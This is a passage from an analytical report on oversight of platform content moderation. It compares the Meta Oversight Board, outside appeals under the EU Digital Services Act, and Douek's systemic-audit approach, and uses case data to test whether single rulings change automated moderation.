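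Carozza also said he had never liked the comparison with a court. The comparison encouraged the Board to wait for cases, rule narrowly and stay silent on Meta's other conduct. "I think that has constrained us," he said. He agreed that the Board had room to speak more generally, and said it was planning consultations on child safety.

The comparison is also a poor guide to how the Board's influence works. Lower-court judges read a supreme court's judgment and apply it to their own cases. The charter makes the Board's past decisions "highly persuasive" in its own later ones, but Meta's software keeps applying the old rule until someone at Meta changes it.

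Kate Klonick, a law professor who has chronicled the Board's development, told Platformer that the Board was more like a European inquisitorial body, which gathers views widely before it decides, than the US Supreme Court. She thinks its one great benefit is the open channel it gives civil society. Before the Board existed, a group with a complaint needed to know someone at Facebook, but now it can make its case publicly in one place.

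Outside groups can contribute to the board's reviews, as they did on Community Notes. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, says in *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution* that it sent written evidence, joined a roundtable and was widely cited in the opinion. Some contributors have money at stake. Agence France-Presse, which also commented, is one of more than 80 media organisations that Meta pays for fact-checks, according to Boursorama's *Que sont les "notes de la communauté"*.

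The benefit Klonick describes doesn't depend on the whole leverage argument, because a public record of a complaint can help journalists or regulators even if Meta changes nothing. She still gave the Board a reluctant C, partly because she thinks its reliance on Meta's money makes members less willing to push back. Meta has since extended the funding through 2028, as Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reported.

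### Other platforms and AI developers

The Board's founders hoped that other social media companies would submit to similar oversight, perhaps by the Board itself. In its five-year review of December 2025, the Board conceded that "none have done so" but still offered to work with them. Meta has promoted the idea too. In March 2026 Turner called the Board increasingly well placed to be an "industry-wide resource". The Board's first ruling on account bans, issued that June, set out principles for rival platforms as well as for Meta, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

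Members of the Board have also proposed the model to AI developers. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, published on the Board's website in February 2026, Board member Suzanne Nossel discusses the "constitution" that sets out the values the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. She praises Anthropic for publishing the document but objects that it gives users no rights, no appeals and no independent review. If Claude declines a political question, for example, she thinks it should explain why and whether a less restrictive answer was possible. She recommends an outside body that publishes reasoned decisions, though she admits that the Board is imperfect and "not a court or justice system". Her views are not necessarily those of the full Board.

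Two other members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), made a more detailed proposal that July in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They want frontier AI companies to set up independent bodies that rule on specific decisions. The companies could not take back the funding or dismiss members without cause, and would have to respond publicly to binding rulings and advice. They concede that AI governance differs from content moderation, but they think the same rules for restraining a powerful company apply. Their evidence is the Board's record with Meta, which is still the only company under its oversight. No other platform or AI developer appears to have announced since then that it will join.

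## The case for giving every user an outside appeal

Supporters of the due-process view think a platform owes a hearing to each person its decision harms, even if nobody learns anything about the system from it. They can accept that a ruling in one case may lead Meta to repair a faulty classifier, but accounts the classifier has already disabled stay disabled until somebody looks at them again.

This view holds platforms to a standard that people already expect of public authorities. A tax office can't refuse to correct one family's bill just because its bills are right on average. A critic might answer that Instagram is a private service and that an unhappy user can leave. The strength of that objection depends on what people lose when a platform shuts them out.

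### Lost accounts, missing reasons and automatic refusals

The Oversight Board received more than 750 valid comments on its first case about a disabled account. According to the Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), most came from users who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many had lost friends, business contacts and followers, and users described harm to their mental health and finances. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said hackers had misused their accounts. Some opened a new account just to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes round-the-clock support, and still got no useful help.

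The Board treats these experiences as anecdotal, and people who accept their bans have little reason to write in. Still, the comments show that someone can lose far more from a ban than from a removed post.

Users also need reasons, because they can't contest an accusation without knowing what it is. SMEX (2026), a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, argued in its submission that a notice should contain the reasons for a decision and an accessible way to challenge it. One American user wrote on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* that Meta had reinstated his account several times after finding no violation, then banned him permanently without identifying any post. His story is unverified, but the Board confirmed that Meta's published rules are confusing. One page says that a user may face a 30-day restriction on creating content after five strikes, and another says ten.

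Some commenters said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Oversight Board considers an appeal ineffective if the same automated process reviews the same decision with the same inputs. It wants platforms to let users argue their case in writing and to prioritize borderline cases for human review, especially when someone could lose an account over a single violation.

### The disabled account and the activist's video

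An account with more than 70,000 followers posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta did not review either promptly. The journalist complained to people she knew at Meta, who twice passed her complaint to internal teams. The first time, Meta removed a post that made sexual allegations about her. The second time, it found the bullseye images and permanently disabled the account. The Board upheld the ban in June 2026 but said that a user without such connections would have had no recourse.

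It also thought the delay had been unfair to the account's owner, who might have changed his behaviour if Meta had acted sooner. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but only by stopping him from broadcasting live. Instagram has no temporary suspension between that penalty and a permanent ban.

The ruling supports the due-process view, but the Board couldn't give banned users the hearing it recommended. Meta had referred the case, and the Board received no statement from the man who lost his account. The Board's charter and bylaws don't let it take appeals from banned users, so the commenters who described their bans couldn't get a decision on them.

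People who report a post can also fail to get a hearing. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) concerns a young woman who had appeared on the news as a volunteer for a women's health campaign. Someone altered the footage to show her announcing an official health role and giving advice about eating while eating junk food. Commenters ridiculed her weight and her hijab. A user reported the video for bullying and appealed when it stayed up, but Meta did not prioritise the report or the appeal for human review. Both closed automatically, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

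After the Board raised the case, Meta assessed the video and decided that it broke no rule. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the post contained no "statements of inferiority about physical appearance" and that the rule against unwanted manipulated imagery doesn't cover fabrications of what a person did. That rule also required the woman to report the video herself. The Board overturned Meta's decision on 17 September 2026.

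Guaranteed human review inside Meta would not have been enough here, since the company defended its decision after considering the case. The outcome changed because someone outside the company had the power to overrule it.

The Scottish councillor, whose case was decided the same day, had reported the deepfake of herself. Meta's systems did not send it for human review, and both appeals failed, as Constantin reported. According to Engadget, Meta told the Board that it had left the video up partly because none of its "trusted partner" organisations had flagged it.

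Similar failures go back several years. In a 2023 case about a post mocking a woman's injuries, the Oversight Board found that Meta automatically closed any report nobody had reviewed within 48 hours. The post stayed up for nearly two years. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images* describes a user who reported an explicit image of an Indian public figure. The report and the appeal were both closed automatically because nobody had reviewed them in time. The Board chooses its cases, so these examples can't show how often Meta closes reports without review.

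### Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act

The DSA gives users in the EU a legal right to an internal complaint and an outside review, except on the smallest platforms. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and for free. They can complain about decisions to remove or demote a post, suspend an account or stop someone earning money from their content. A person who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and it must tell the user the outcome, the reasons and the options for outside review.

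Article 20 bars platforms from deciding these complaints from EU users solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. But it doesn't specify how closely a person must review a complaint. An employee who approves the software's answer after a few seconds might satisfy the wording while giving the complaint very little scrutiny.

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to any certified body that covers it, without first finishing the platform's internal complaint process. National regulators certify the bodies after checking their independence, expertise and procedures. A body can charge users no more than a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses has to reimburse the platform only if they acted in manifest bad faith.

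Both sides must engage with the body in good faith, though a platform may refuse if a body has already resolved a dispute about the same content on the same grounds. The result does not bind the platform, and either side can still go to court.

Because users choose the body and platforms pay it, a body could attract more business by usually favouring users. The law limits this risk by capping the platforms' fees at the body's costs and forbidding the body to link its reviewers' pay to the outcome. Regulators can also withdraw a body's certification.

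The certified bodies include User Rights in Germany, ADROIT in Malta and Appeals Centre Europe in Ireland. Appeals Centre Europe made 637 decisions in the first half of 2025, according to the monthly counts in its *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025*. If that count is comparable with the European Commission's total of just over 1,800 for the same six months, the other bodies together made about two-thirds of the decisions.

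### From form to decision at Appeals Centre Europe

In December 2025 a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. Both nipples were blurred, in line with Meta's rules. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* includes the case and sets out the steps such a dispute follows.

1. The user creates an account on the Appeals Centre's website and completes a short form, free of charge. The form is available in seven languages, though the disputed post can be in most languages spoken in the EU.
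2. Staff check that the dispute falls within the body's scope and that the user has supplied enough information.
3. Staff ask the platform for the disputed content. For an account suspension, they ask for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. If nothing arrives within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour.
4. Reviewers compare the platform's decision with the platform's own policies and exceptions, taking human rights into account. They don't rule on whether the content was illegal.
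5. The Appeals Centre sends its decision to the user and the platform, on average 65 days after the dispute began.

The Appeals Centre found for the photographer and recommended that Facebook restore the picture for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

The Appeals Centre received about 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible. Facebook accounted for 5,194 of the eligible disputes, Instagram for 4,955, TikTok for 1,738, YouTube for 488, Threads for 40 and Pinterest for 8.

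Users wanted an account back in 44 per cent of eligible disputes. Another 39 per cent concerned posts the platform had left up, and only 16 per cent came from people who wanted their own posts restored. The remaining 1 per cent were about pages and groups.

Eligible disputes rose from 177 in April 2025 to almost 1,600 in March 2026. Much of this growth came because the Appeals Centre began covering Instagram in May 2025 and account suspensions in June. Organisations that submit disputes in bulk also helped make March the busiest month. The rise is therefore weak evidence that platforms were making more mistakes.

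The Appeals Centre would also turn away some of the people who complained most bitterly to the Oversight Board. It doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it can't help a user whom Meta has falsely accused of posting such material. That user would need to find another certified body willing to take the case, or go to court.

### Who uses the right to appeal

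One objection is that appeals help people who know the rules and have time to pursue a complaint. The Appeals Centre's figures partly support this. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 disputes in which its reviewers saw the content came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech: digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium. Belgium, with about 12 million people, produced more eligible disputes than Germany, which has about seven times the population. The Belgian organisation's submissions may be part of the reason.

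Language is another barrier. The form is available in seven languages, but not in Slovak, Romanian or Greek, so someone who reads only one of these three needs help to complain. An organisation like digiQ can provide that help. Most of its disputes concerned Slovak hate speech that the platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed.

Organised complainants can also act for people who are unlikely to complain themselves. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The players should arguably not have to file hundreds of disputes themselves.

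Bans are different because the person who lost the account usually has to appeal. By March 2026, individuals had sent the Appeals Centre more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, so ordinary users do find it. But only a little over 5,000 of those requests were within its scope.

Platforms control much of what users know about dispute settlement. The DSA requires them to tell users about it clearly, but Appeals Centre Europe complains that they have made no progress. In July 2025 a network of certified bodies asked TikTok to improve its notices. TikTok expected to make changes by the end of the year, but it did not reply when the network followed up in December.

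Inequality between users seems a reason to improve access to appeals rather than abolish them. Without a formal procedure, people with contacts inside the company still get a review, as the threatened journalist did. A public form in seven languages is fairer, even if campaign groups use it most.

### The cost if more people appealed

Outside appeals cost little in total at present because so few people make them. At the rate of the first half of 2026, TikTok removes about 208 million uploads a year in the EU. The table below shows what would happen if users took a small share of these removals to an outside body. It assumes that a dispute costs €100 and that one reviewer decides ten a day on 220 working days a year. Neither the cost nor the workload estimate comes from a certified body.

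| Share of TikTok's EU removals appealed | Disputes a year | Cost a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 million | €208 million | 950 |
| 3% | 6.2 million | €624 million | 2,800 |
| 5% | 10.4 million | €1.04 billion | 4,700 |

At 3 per cent, the cost would be about €3.30 a year for each of TikTok's 189 million monthly users in the EU. A large platform could probably afford that. Recruiting the reviewers might be harder, since the 2,800 needed would equal three-quarters of TikTok's own moderation workforce for the EU and would have to cover the same range of languages. At 3 per cent, TikTok alone would produce about 260 times as many disputes as Appeals Centre Europe received in a year for all the platforms it covers.

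TikTok's total includes deleted comments, which few people would take to an outside body, so even 3 per cent may be too high. A narrower estimate counts only users who have already lost an internal appeal. Platforms in the EU rejected about 115 million internal appeals over two years, or 58 million a year. If 3 per cent of those went to an outside body, there would be about 1.7 million disputes a year, at a cost of €173 million across all platforms. Around 800 reviewers could handle them. Limiting the right to users who lose their accounts or face other severe penalties would reduce the number again, but it would abandon the principle that everyone gets a hearing.

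The cost could also push platforms to make fewer mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe charges the platform for every dispute it decides, whichever side wins, so a platform can save money by giving users less to complain about or by telling fewer of them that they can appeal. For now the sums are too small to encourage either. At €100 each, the 10,285 decisions the Appeals Centre made in the year to March 2026 would have cost all the platforms together about €1 million.

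## The case for overseeing the system instead of single decisions

Dispute settlement bodies and the Oversight Board both start from individual disputes. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thinks this makes them miss the choices that matter most. By the time a classifier scores a post, the platform has already trained the model, set the threshold, hired reviewers for some languages and not others, and designed the buttons that let the post spread. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she urged lawmakers to oversee those earlier choices.

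### Moderation as administration

Like the supporters of individual appeals, Douek looks to public administration, but she draws a different lesson. Agencies that decide in bulk weigh the benefit of each extra safeguard against its cost and delay. She told Hendrix (2022) on the podcast *The Sunday Show* that people rarely make that calculation about speech because they treat the right to speak as sacred.

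Douek's argument begins with the number of decisions. In Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), which summarises a draft of her article, the writer Cory Doctorow reports that Facebook removed 933 million pieces of content in 2021. Douek calls an operation of that size "mass speech administration" and thinks nobody can understand it by adding up individual judgments. Some decisions will always be wrong. In an earlier article, *Governing Online Speech* (2021), she concluded that the useful questions are what rate of error is reasonable and which kind of error a platform should prefer.

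Many removals also have little to do with what a post says. Some of the material that Russian operatives spread around the 2016 US election was harmless in itself, including Bernie Sanders colouring books. Platforms objected to the way the accounts worked together and hid who was behind them. A reviewer who saw only one of those posts would have found nothing wrong with it. The same is true of a single mild message from a crowd harassing someone.

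Douek then argues that the important choices come before anyone judges a post. Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks, and its systems also blocked volunteers who were making them. A more lenient filter would have spared the volunteers but let through more sellers of counterfeit masks. Facebook had to choose between those errors for everyone at once. It makes a similar choice when it turns on what it calls "break-glass" measures before an election or during unrest, slowing the spread of posts and removing more of them. Douek thinks it can be reasonable to accept more false positives at such times, but outsiders have no data to check whether the measures work.

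Platforms also rely on outsiders for some of these choices, using fact-checkers, a database of terrorist images shared by several companies, and tips from governments. Douek told Hendrix that she had looked hard and still couldn't say how often TikTok removed videos because of a fact-checker's verdict. Other choices affect users without removing anything. When Twitter began asking people whether they wanted to read an article before reposting it, the company reported that 40 per cent more people opened it.

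Douek concludes that correcting errors one by one leaves their causes in place. If a volunteer mask-maker wins an appeal, the same filter can still block the next volunteer. Complaints are also a poor guide to where the errors are. In one of its quarterly reports, the Oversight Board counted 20 appeals from people whose own posts Meta had removed for every appeal against a post it had left up. People care more about their own posts, so Douek saw no reason to believe that Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up.

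At Appeals Centre Europe, however, disputes about posts left up outnumber requests to restore a user's own post by more than two to one, largely because campaign groups submit them. Which way complaints are biased therefore depends on who knows about a procedure and has time to use it. This still supports Douek's claim that complaints are an unreliable sample, and some harms produce no complaints at all. Before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, for example, much of the relevant discussion took place in private groups whose members had no wish to report each other.

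The claim that correcting errors is not enough is easier to defend than the conclusion that reviewers should look elsewhere. A single post, the Colombian police cartoon, led the Board to a faulty entry in a matching bank. Douek accepts that an individual error can be an early warning, but she objects to treating it as proof that the whole system is inadequate, or treating its correction as a repair of the system. Carozza, the Board's co-chair, has said much the same about the Board's own cases.

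### What Douek would change

One of Douek's proposals is to give enforcement staff separate managers and judge them on separate goals, much as banks separate employees whose incentives conflict. She intends this to prevent what journalists had reported at Facebook, where lobbyists and growth teams interfered when moderators tried to enforce the rules. An appeal might correct the result in a few of those cases, but only months later and only for the people who complained.

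She would also make each platform publish an annual plan that explains the purpose of its rules, how it will enforce them and what could go wrong. Writing the plan would force managers to think about risks in advance and give outsiders a record to judge them against later. Platforms would then report whether they had complied. They would also have to keep data on how they make decisions and disclose where their errors cluster, how well demotion and labels work as alternatives to removal, and how often governments ask them to take posts down.

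Appeals would continue in a different form, which Douek calls an "aggregated claim". A reviewer would examine all the decisions against users under one rule over a certain period. Meta handled the 215 appeals over the Colombian cartoon separately, and the image stayed in the bank. A reviewer who saw them all together would have had good reason to ask what they had in common.

An outside regulator would take complaints, investigate, and punish companies that failed to make the required disclosures. Douek doesn't expect this to produce good moderation quickly. She compares it with the US Federal Trade Commission's practice of holding companies to their published privacy policies. That practice did little to dictate what the policies said, but it built up evidence and political support for stronger privacy rules. Even Doctorow, who found the article exciting, thought its criticism was sharper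 than its recommendations.

### Klonick's reply

Douek presents her approach as an alternative to a "standard picture" in which moderation resembles a hierarchy of courts, and she holds earlier scholars partly responsible for that picture. Kate Klonick replied in the Harvard Law Review's online forum that those scholars had never described moderation that way (*Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, 2023).

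In the footnote defining the picture, Douek cites eight works without explaining why she chose them. One is Klonick's own *The New Governors* (2018), which said that automated screening did the vast majority of moderation and repeatedly warned against analogies with the First Amendment, the US constitution's protection of free speech. Another, by the law professor Kyle Langvardt, describes the habit of demanding a hearing for every user, but does so to show its limits. Judging by the passages she reproduces, Klonick has the stronger case. The dispute matters less for policy, because lawmakers can rely too heavily on appeals whoever gave them the idea. Klonick would blame the press and the lawmakers.

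Klonick's other objections concern the remedies. She argues that individual decisions are parts of the system, so an approach that discards them can't cover the whole. She worries that treating individual decisions and the system as competing concerns will undo procedural protections that advocates spent years winning. She also doubts that more reporting will end what Douek calls "accountability theatre". She cites Ethan Bernstein's factory study, which found that closer observation could lead workers to hide what they did more carefully. A platform that has to publish an annual plan may similarly put its effort into writing a good plan instead of improving its moderation.

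Klonick's most serious concern is state power. Douek wants a government body to oversee the quality of moderation but admits that people disagree deeply about what quality means. Klonick thinks few things could be worse for a democracy than giving an agency "blank-check authority" to enforce such a vague standard on citizens' speech. The danger is greatest with automated filters because users may never learn that a filter blocked anything.

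Douek had partly answered this concern before Klonick raised it. She told Hendrix that the US government could not constitutionally set a platform's error rate or tell it which kind of error to prefer. The regulator she proposed would check whether companies disclosed their plans and carried them out. But Klonick points out that Douek also anticipates "more specific standards and mandates" in the published article. Douek doesn't say where those should stop.

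Klonick and Douek agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Klonick accepts that moderation is a complex system full of trade-offs, that nobody can make it perfect, and that courts are a poor model for it. She even accepts that individual decisions send weak signals back to the system and often help users too little and too late. Douek later gave the Board more credit, writing in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024) that it had brought about meaningful reforms inside Meta, although she criticised it for tracking whether Meta carried out its recommendations and not whether users benefited.

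Advocates of overseeing the system still disagree about whether individual appeals help reform it or distract from reforming it, and about how far to trust a government with that reform.

### Risk assessments and audits in EU law

The Digital Services Act combines oversight of single decisions with oversight of the system. It gives users a right to appeal and places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The main extra duties follow a yearly cycle.

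1. Under Article 34, the platform assesses the "systemic risks" that its service creates or worsens. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The platform has to consider how its moderation and recommender systems, among other things, affect each risk.
2. Under Article 35, it takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. It might redesign a feature, adjust its ranking software or change how quickly it reviews reports.
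3. Under Article 37, it pays an independent organisation to audit its compliance. The auditor can demand data, enter premises and question staff. Its opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and if it can't reach a conclusion on some point it must explain why. Unless the opinion is positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify doing something else.
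4. Under Article 42, the platform publishes its risk assessment, its measures, the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information from the public versions, but regulators get the full text.

A platform must also assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. In 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over a programme that rewarded people for using the app. The Commission feared the programme could harm children's mental health and, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, complained that TikTok had not properly assessed the risks before the launch. TikTok later withdrew the programme from the EU. Neither the Oversight Board nor a dispute settlement body could have taken up the case, because there was no disputed post.

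The duties can also apply to a threshold. In the earlier invented batch of 1,000 posts, lowering the threshold to 0.70 caught more hate speech but raised the number of wrong removals from 1 to 18. The DSA requires the platform to consider both the hate speech and the lost expression, but it doesn't specify which setting is better. An auditor can ask who chose 0.70, whether they measured both kinds of error and what other settings they tried. If one of the 18 users whose posts were wrongly removed went to a dispute settlement body, it could recommend restoring that post, but the threshold would stay at 0.70.

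The table compares Douek's proposals with the nearest duties in the DSA.

| Douek's proposal | Nearest DSA duty | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Annual moderation plan | Yearly risk assessment (Article 34) | The DSA also covers harm to society from content that breaks no rule |
| Quality checks and audits | Yearly independent audit (Article 37) | The DSA audit tests compliance with the law, which sets no standard of quality for moderation |
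| Wall between enforcement staff and lobbying or growth teams | Independent compliance officers (Article 41) | The officers monitor compliance with the DSA, but moderators can still work under the same managers as other staff |
| Disclosure of where errors cluster | Accuracy indicators for automated moderation, by EU language (Articles 15 and 42) | Platforms calculate the indicators themselves |
| Aggregated claims | None | Dispute settlement bodies decide cases one at a time |

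Douek cares most about the difference in the first row. She would ask whether a platform is likely to fail at enforcing its own rules. The DSA also requires the platform to assess what its service might do to society, and people disagree about how dangerous a given kind of speech is. Suppose a platform allows users to question the safety of vaccines. An auditor applying Douek's test would have nothing to examine, since nobody has broken a rule. Under the DSA, the platform would have to consider whether those posts, and its ranking of them, endanger public health. The EU's version covers more of what users see, including distribution decisions, but gives a regulator more influence over lawful speech. Douek thinks a similar law would be unconstitutional in the United States.

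Klonick thinks Douek underrated the DSA, which varies a platform's duties with its size and covers automated choices that platforms make in advance. In *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, Eder (2024) is also hopeful and describes the assessments as part of a "virtuous loop" for addressing the social harms of moderation. Eder co-founded User Rights, the German dispute settlement body, so he evidently sees a use for individual appeals too.

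### What a system audit can find

An auditor can't learn how a platform treats its users from its published rules alone. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Content Moderation Needs Auditing at Scale Starting with Israel and Palestine* argues that somebody also has to examine how platforms enforce those rules. The Oversight Board had recommended such an examination in 2021, when it reviewed a post that an Egyptian user had shared from Al Jazeera and called for an independent study of Meta's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew.

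BSR, a consultancy that Meta hired, reported in 2022 that Meta had enforced its rules too heavily on Arabic posts and too lightly on Hebrew ones. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. No appeal over an Arabic post could have revealed the missing Hebrew classifier. Yet the inquiry began with a single post, which supports Klonick's view that case review and system review can work together.

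Auditors could routinely do some of this work with records the DSA already requires. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* proposes two checks. In the first, software extracts the totals from a platform's transparency report and recalculates them from its entries in the DSA Transparency Database. If the report says the platform removed 50,000 comments for hate speech between January and June, the database should contain about 50,000 matching statements of reasons. A mismatch would give auditors reason to question the platform, but a match wouldn't prove that the records are accurate, because the platform wrote both.

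The second check uses the platform's own data, which regulators and approved researchers can request under Article 40 of the DSA. The checker would collect everything the platform moderated in a given period, use AI to sort it by type of violation, reconstruct the statement of reasons each item should have had, and compare the reconstructed statements with the database. This could expose restrictions that the platform failed to report or described wrongly. The sorting software would also make errors, so people would have to examine a sample of the disagreements before accusing the platform.

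Getting the data may be the harder part. According to the same paper, researchers who tried to use Article 40 had trouble finding the request forms, met restrictive criteria and received slow, vague answers. Auditors have stronger rights of access under Article 37, but they would learn from these two checks only whether a platform had described its decisions accurately. To judge whether the platform's threshold was sensible, they would need to see the errors at other thresholds, which the platform may never have measured.

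### Paperwork, payment and the yearly cycle

Many sympathetic readers worry that companies will comply with a system of plans and audits only on paper. Ari Waldman, who praised a draft of Douek's article in the online law journal Jotwell, warned of "managerialism and performative theatre" and called compliance models risky at best unless the rule of law constrains them. Douek herself told Hendrix that she had read many transparency reports and was "none the wiser" about how well Facebook enforced its rules.

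In the DSA Transparency Database, platforms can fill in the compulsory fields with general categories and leave the informative ones empty. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* reports that platforms rarely link to the rule they applied and that, when they call a post illegal, they usually don't say why. An auditor who checked only whether a platform had submitted its statements of reasons could be satisfied with entries that explain almost nothing.

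Daphne Keller, a Stanford lawyer who used to work for Google, wrote *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* for Lawfare in 2024. She argued that laws such as the DSA are turning moderation into a compliance function like those in banks, with standard procedures and records that regulators and auditors can check. Such procedures can make a platform more consistent, but she worries that speech is hard to standardise and that a company may come to favour what it can count and document over careful judgment about what people mean.

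A manager with a limited budget might have to choose between closing every report within 24 hours and giving a Slovak-speaking reviewer 20 minutes to assess an ambiguous joke. The longer review produces a better decision but worsens the closing-time figure, which an auditor can verify in an afternoon. Whether audits push platforms to favour speed depends on what the auditors test. If they examine the decisions as well as the closing times, the manager has a reason to pay for both.

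Another weakness is that the audited company hires and pays the auditor. Article 37 limits this conflict of interest. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the preceding 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. But the auditor still risks losing the contract if the platform dislikes its findings. Platforms also fund the other two kinds of review, but Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust, and the user picks the dispute settlement body. Audits are the easiest of the three for a company to influence because it picks the auditor itself.

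Finally, an annual audit is also a periodic review. Douek wanted oversight to be "proactive and continuous", yet her main proposal is a plan that companies publish once a year, and software can change much faster than that. If a platform lowers its removal threshold during a crisis in November and raises it again in January, an auditor may learn of the change only after the platform has reversed it. The auditor can still find out what happened if the platform kept good records, and Article 34 requires it to keep the documents behind each risk assessment for at least three years. In the meantime, people whose posts were removed in November would have to rely on an appeal.

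## Whether one ruling changes many automated decisions

If the leverage argument is right, a ruling on one post will correct decisions about many others. Five of the Oversight Board's cases have enough published detail to test this.

| Case | What went wrong | What Meta changed | Published measure | Compared with | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian police cartoon | A reviewer put a harmless image in a matching bank | The bank entry, then the handling of wrong entries | None | Nothing | Nobody, publicly |
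| "Marg bar Khamenei" | Meta treated a protest slogan as a threat | Guidance to reviewers | 29% more Instagram posts with the slogan | The same accounts before the change | The Board |
| "Shaheed" | A rule presumed that the word was praise | The rule | 19.5% more daily posts with the word and over 50,000 views | The months before the change | The Board |
| Breast cancer images | A classifier missed words printed on a picture | The classifier | 1,000 more posts sent to human review in 28 days | What the old software would have removed | Meta |
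| Cross-check | Prominent users' posts stayed up for weeks awaiting review | The review queue | 96% less time to resolve 90% of tasks | The previous half-year | Meta |

The Oversight Board cites all five in its five-year review as evidence of its influence, so they probably look better than a random selection from the roughly 300 recommendations it had made by then.

### One wrong entry in a matching bank

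The Colombian police cartoon is a nearly ideal case for the leverage argument. One wrong entry had caused every removal, so Meta could stop them all by deleting it. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 had won without the Board's help, so its involvement mainly benefited people who had never appealed.

The public doesn't know how many people that was. Meta kept the number of removals secret because, it said, the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Oversight Board said only that the number was significant, even for a company of Meta's size.

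It is harder to tell whether the ruling prevented similar errors. The cartoon had already triggered an alert at Meta, but the Board could not establish whether the engineers who received it told anyone responsible for re-examining the image. Better detection alone would therefore not have saved the cartoon.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022) describes how the company was correcting errors in its image banks. Alerts go to operations staff, who move wrong entries to a bank of cleared images. For some established banks, staff remove heavily appealed entries within 48 hours. Meta also expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals until someone has reviewed it again.

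A circuit breaker would have limited the damage but might not have undone it. Facebook removed the cartoon 16 months after it was posted, which suggests that the software was searching old posts as well as new uploads. Such a search can remove many copies before the first user appeals, and pausing the entry afterwards does not restore them.

Meta said it would improve its banks gradually, but refused to publish how often harmless images enter them by mistake. The Board has since credited the company with a dedicated team and a mechanism for detecting "spikes", but neither has said how many wrong entries the mechanism caught. The correction reached every copy of one cartoon, but nobody has shown how much it helped with images wrongly banked later.

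### New guidance on a protest slogan

"Marg bar Khamenei" literally means "death to Khamenei", who was Iran's supreme leader at the time of the case, but protesters also use it to mean "down with Khamenei". According to the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan*, a moderator removed a Facebook post containing the slogan after a user reported it. The Board advised Meta to tell its reviewers that the slogan did not break the rule against threats when people used it in connection with protests in Iran. It also recommended cancelling the penalties for earlier uses, and Meta agreed to both recommendations.

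The Board then used CrowdTangle, a research tool that Meta has since retired, to count posts containing the slogan on the same pages, groups and accounts before and after the change. Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* (2025) reports that these posts increased by about 30 per cent on Instagram (the Board's figure is 29 per cent). On Facebook groups and pages, the Board found no statistically significant difference. The post that started the case was on Facebook, but the Board's five-year review mentions only the increase on Instagram.

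The statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the Instagram result, but it can't rule out outside events. Protests had continued since Jina Mahsa Amini died in police custody in September 2022, and the Oversight Board noted that they were still under way while it deliberated. If the protests grew, people would have posted the slogan more often even if no reviewer had read the new guidance. If they shrank, a drop in posting might have hidden a real improvement, which could also explain the Facebook result.

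A control group would help separate the effect of the guidance from that of the protests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that posts with the slogan rose from 1,000 to 1,290 a month, while posts with another protest slogan that Meta had never restricted rose from 1,000 to 1,200. The protests would then explain most of the increase, and the guidance would have raised the number of posts by only about 7 or 8 per cent, from 1,200 to 1,290. The Board does not appear to have published such a comparison.

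### A new rule for one word

The "shaheed" opinion led to a bigger change because here the problem was the written rule itself. The Oversight Board said the policy had censored millions of people. Meta accepted most of the recommendations and ended the blanket ban.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) explains where the 19.5 per cent comes from. The Board's data team collected 31,498 posts through the Meta Content Library, another research tool, and compared March to August 2024 (184 days) with October 2024 to April 2025 (212 days). If the whole sample consisted of posts with more than 50,000 views, the average rose from about 72 posts a day to 86.

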